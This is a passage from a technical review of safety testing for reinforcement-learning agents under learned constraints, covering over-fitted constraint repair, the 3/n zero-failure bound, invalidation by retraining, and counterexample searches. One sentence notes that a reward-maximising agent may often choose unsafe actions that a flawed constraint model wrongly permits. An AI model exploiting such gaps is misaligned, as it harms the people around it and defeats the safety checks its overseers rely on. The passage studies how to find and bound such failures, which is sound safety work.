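A constraint model can be wrong even when its accuracy is high. In the eight-queens experiment, the learned model scored 99% but was wrong in every run, because three relations were enough to fit all 184 cases and the correct model uses eight. The cases included all 92 solutions, so the model's only errors were invalid boards that it accepted. More invalid boards could have exposed these errors, but the experiment stopped at 184 cases to keep the numbers of valid and invalid boards equal. On the Golomb ruler, the solver reached its 12-hour limit with both 800 and 1,600 cases.

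As the Sudoku model neared the correct one, its remaining errors were mostly extra constraints, which only further valid grids could remove. In an agent, such constraints would forbid safe actions. The method also can't make up for a missing variable, such as the wetness of the floor.

### Over-fitted constraints and their repair

Even with the right variables and relations, a learner that has seen few cases can mistake a coincidence for a rule. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner with two solved 4×4 Sudoku grids. If both happen to have four different numbers on the main diagonal, the learner adds a rule that the numbers on that diagonal must always differ.

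Their system starts with a few valid solutions and collects every pattern that holds in all of them, such as "all different" or a limit on a sum, as a candidate constraint. It then tests the candidates one at a time, using cases that break the candidate being tested but satisfy all the others. If the oracle accepts such a case, the system drops the constraint. If the oracle rejects it, the constraint becomes only slightly more credible, because the case may have broken a rule that the system hasn't learned yet. Each rejection multiplies the odds by $0.58/0.42$, or about 1.4, and the system accepts a constraint once its probability reaches 90%. A constraint that starts at 60% therefore needs six rejections. This caution would have helped the robot on the wet floor, which accepted $m \ne b$ after one collision.

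A rejected constraint may be nearly right. Suppose five machines seem to share a load limit of 20, but the limit applies to only four. The system tries leaving out the first, middle or last machine, and tests each shorter constraint the same way.

The table gives results from five starting solutions. Without refinement, the system treats all the initial patterns as correct and learns only the remaining simple constraints through queries.

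| Problem | Patterns found at the start | Constraints in the correct model | Valid solutions accepted (without / with refinement) | Queries (without / with refinement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 49 | 27 | 82% / 100% | 450 / 808 |
| Champions League groups | 27 | 19 | 71% / 100% | 61 / 251 |
| Exam timetable | 46 | 24 | 64% / 100% | 124 / 172 |
| Allocation of virtual machines | 118 | 72 | 39% / 100% | 145 / 351 |
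| Nurse roster | 68 | 21 | 33% / 100% | 189 / 275 |

These figures come from the main comparison. In a second comparison in the same paper, the figures for the unrefined models are even lower for four of the five problems, such as 11% for the virtual machines. Starting with more solutions helps, but even with 50, the unrefined nurse roster model accepted only 85% of valid rosters.

None of the solutions sampled from the learned models broke a true rule, with or without refinement. Over-fitting produced only false prohibitions here, because the initial patterns came only from valid solutions. BayesAcq and SeqAcq can make the more dangerous error of leaving out true rules.

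The repair assumes that the candidate set contains the correct constraints. The system also accepts a suspect constraint if every case that breaks it breaks at least one other candidate, so it would accept two wrong constraints that imply each other.

### What a series of tests without failures proves

Balafas and colleagues judged each model by 100 sampled solutions, and a perfect score on 100 samples leaves room for error. If each independent run of an agent fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

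$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
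|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The shielded robot described earlier completed 18 episodes without a collision, which is too few for the approximation. The exact formula gives a limit of about 15%.

A failure limit of 0.1% per run may be too high. At that rate, a warehouse with 100 robots that each make 50 trips a day would have up to five failures a day. The result also depends on what counts as a run, since a test of one-minute trips gives no direct limit on the failure rate for hour-long trips.

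The rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. A thousand restarts from one saved state all test the same situation, so they are not independent samples of the agent's work. The starting positions, floors and obstacles must also occur as often in the tests as they will in use. If one real floor in five is wet and all the simulated floors are dry, the limit applies only to dry floors. A failure that the simulator doesn't report counts as a success.

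One failure in the series raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. An engineer will usually want to correct the fault, but must then restart the test count from zero for the corrected system.

### Why retraining cancels the result

The limit applies to one agent acting under one constraint model. Suppose the model wrongly permits an unsafe action, and this causes the current agent to fail once in 10,000 trips. The agent has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure. Further training could then teach it a faster route on which the same mistake causes failures in 10% of trips, even though the rules haven't changed.

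Research on self-driving cars treats updates in the same way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes a constant failure rate only for a finalised version in unchanging conditions. It allows the rate to change after a major update, such as thorough retraining of a machine-learning component, or a move to another country.

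Repeated retraining also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If an engineer tests 14 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The engineer should therefore finish training, freeze the policy and the constraints, and fix the number of test runs before testing begins.

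If the constraint model is tested separately from the agent, the result still holds after the agent is retrained. A program can draw cases at random from those the model allows and run each one in the simulator. If 3,000 such cases all turn out safe, at most about 0.1% of the allowed cases are unsafe, whichever agent uses the model. This figure is a poor guide to how often an agent will choose the unsafe cases, because an agent that maximises reward may choose them often. Sampling the forbidden cases in the same way would estimate the share that are actually safe, which can't be learned from the agent's own runs.

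### Searching for the failures that remain

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, 3,000 runs have only a 26% chance of including a failure. A directed search uses each result to choose a more dangerous test next.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, search for failures by varying starting conditions and uncertain physical quantities. For a cart that balances a pole, these include the pole's length, the mass and the strength of the push. Each run gets a score that is negative if it breaks the safety rule, much like the robustness scores for temporal logic. The program uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each new setting, as in Yifru and Baheri's method, here looking for the lowest score. After finding a failure, it removes that area from the search to look for different failures.

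They applied up to 200 tests to policies that had already converged to a high reward. They then corrected each policy with a targeted update. This update trains a second policy on the failures, starting just before the first violation, and moves the original policy towards it. The table compares the number of failures found in these policies with the number found after other kinds of training.

| Task | Original policy, average | Trained with a penalty for violations | Retrained from scratch with the failures included | Targeted update |
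|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 174 | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 45 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 5 | 0 |

These counts show that an agent that earns a high reward can still have many failures, but they are not failure rates, because the search deliberately looks for failures. In some of its failures, the lander earned more than 200 points because it landed smoothly but too far from the target. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that no failures remained after the targeted update, but their own table lists 89 for the pendulum.

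A refinement loop could add such failures to its log and revise the constraints instead of the policy. The search should also vary quantities that the constraint model leaves out. If the robot's failures clustered at low floor friction, the engineer would have found that friction was the missing variable. But the method needs a score that changes smoothly, so a simulator that reports only "safe" or "failed" gives it little guidance. The method also can't handle rules about the order or timing of events, and a search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

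A second method searches the agent's own records for dangerous combinations of steps. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) group the recorded states into boxes, label each box safe or unsafe, and estimate from the log how often each action leads from one box to another. A program then checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe box in this model can exceed a set limit. If it can, the program extracts the smallest part of the model that is enough to exceed the limit, which they call a probabilistic counterexample. For example, if the limit is 20% and an agent can fail along three separate routes with probabilities of 12%, 9% and 4%, the first two are enough to form a counterexample because they add up to 21%.

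Ji and Filieri use recorded steps to turn each counterexample into a small simulation where the agent practises avoiding the failure. The agent then returns to the full environment, where their program monitors its failure rate with a statistical test. The program restarts the test after each practice phase because the agent now behaves differently.

| Task | Safety rate, standard training | Safety rate with counterexamples |
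|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Frozen lake, slippery | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Grid with continuous positions | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% |

Violations fell by about 29%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 40.3% on average, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. The safety rates cover all of training, including the early mistakes, so they don't measure how safe the finished agents are.

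Engineers can use a counterexample to decide where to concentrate further test runs, and finding one took less than four seconds on average in every task. But the boxes contain only what the agent has already experienced, so the method can only show that known dangers add up to too much risk. A search over physical quantities can also find situations that the agent has never encountered.

### Learning to recognise what the rules miss

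Some false permissions will probably survive any search, and new ones can appear when a robot is damaged or its surroundings change. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) call the states that a constraint model wrongly treats as safe "hidden unsafe states". They add a second learner, the safety estimator, which learns from the existing safety monitor's warnings which states lead to trouble, so that it can recognise them before the monitor reacts. It then masks the actions that lead to those states.

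On a simulated inverted pendulum, the estimator reduced the number of violations by 37%, mostly early in training, and the controller also learned faster. This is one simple task, and most of the violations still happened. Ro and colleagues had no way to ensure that the estimator covers every unsafe state, or to feed what it has learned back into the monitor's rules. Constraint acquisition could address the second problem by treating the states the estimator flags as suggestions for new tests in the simulator.

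### A guarantee for repeated tasks

In *Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC*, Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli (2020) build a statistical test into the refinement loop. Their controller uses model predictive control, meaning it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It repeats one task from the same starting point and is given only some of the constraints it must satisfy.

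After each attempt, a program marks which of the visited states broke the true limits. A classifier draws a boundary between the good and bad states, and the controller stays inside this boundary on the next attempt. The boundary changes only when an attempt produces new violations. If it stays the same for

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

attempts in a row without a violation, the probability of failure on later attempts is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, this gives 2,995 attempts, which is the $3/n$ rule in another form. The guarantee likewise ends as soon as anyone changes the boundary.

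In a simulated example with two state variables, the maximum acceptable failure rates were 30% and 50%. Showing with 95% confidence that the controllers met these limits would take only nine and five attempts, respectively, with no failures. In 100 further runs, the controllers failed about 1% and 4% of the time, well below the limits.

A second version allows no failures at all. It draws the smallest convex shape around every state found to be safe and keeps the controller inside it. If the true safe region is convex, every point between two safe points is safe, so the shape can't contain an unsafe one. Once the controller can complete the task inside this shape whatever disturbance occurs, it will never break the limits. In the example, the program found such a shape in time for the fourth attempt. The resulting controller had an average cost 4% higher than one that knew the true limits.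 The two riskier controllers had average costs 3% and 7% lower than the one that knew the limits, because their boundaries included some forbidden states.

Both versions assume that the system responds linearly to commands and that engineers know this response exactly, apart from random disturbances of limited size. The unknown limits must be linear inequalities on the state, and the program must label every visited state correctly. Many robots don't meet these conditions. For example, linear limits can't exclude a pillar that the robot may pass on either side, a problem that CERES shares. A slide on a wet floor could also exceed the assumed size of the disturbances, and the guarantee would no longer apply.
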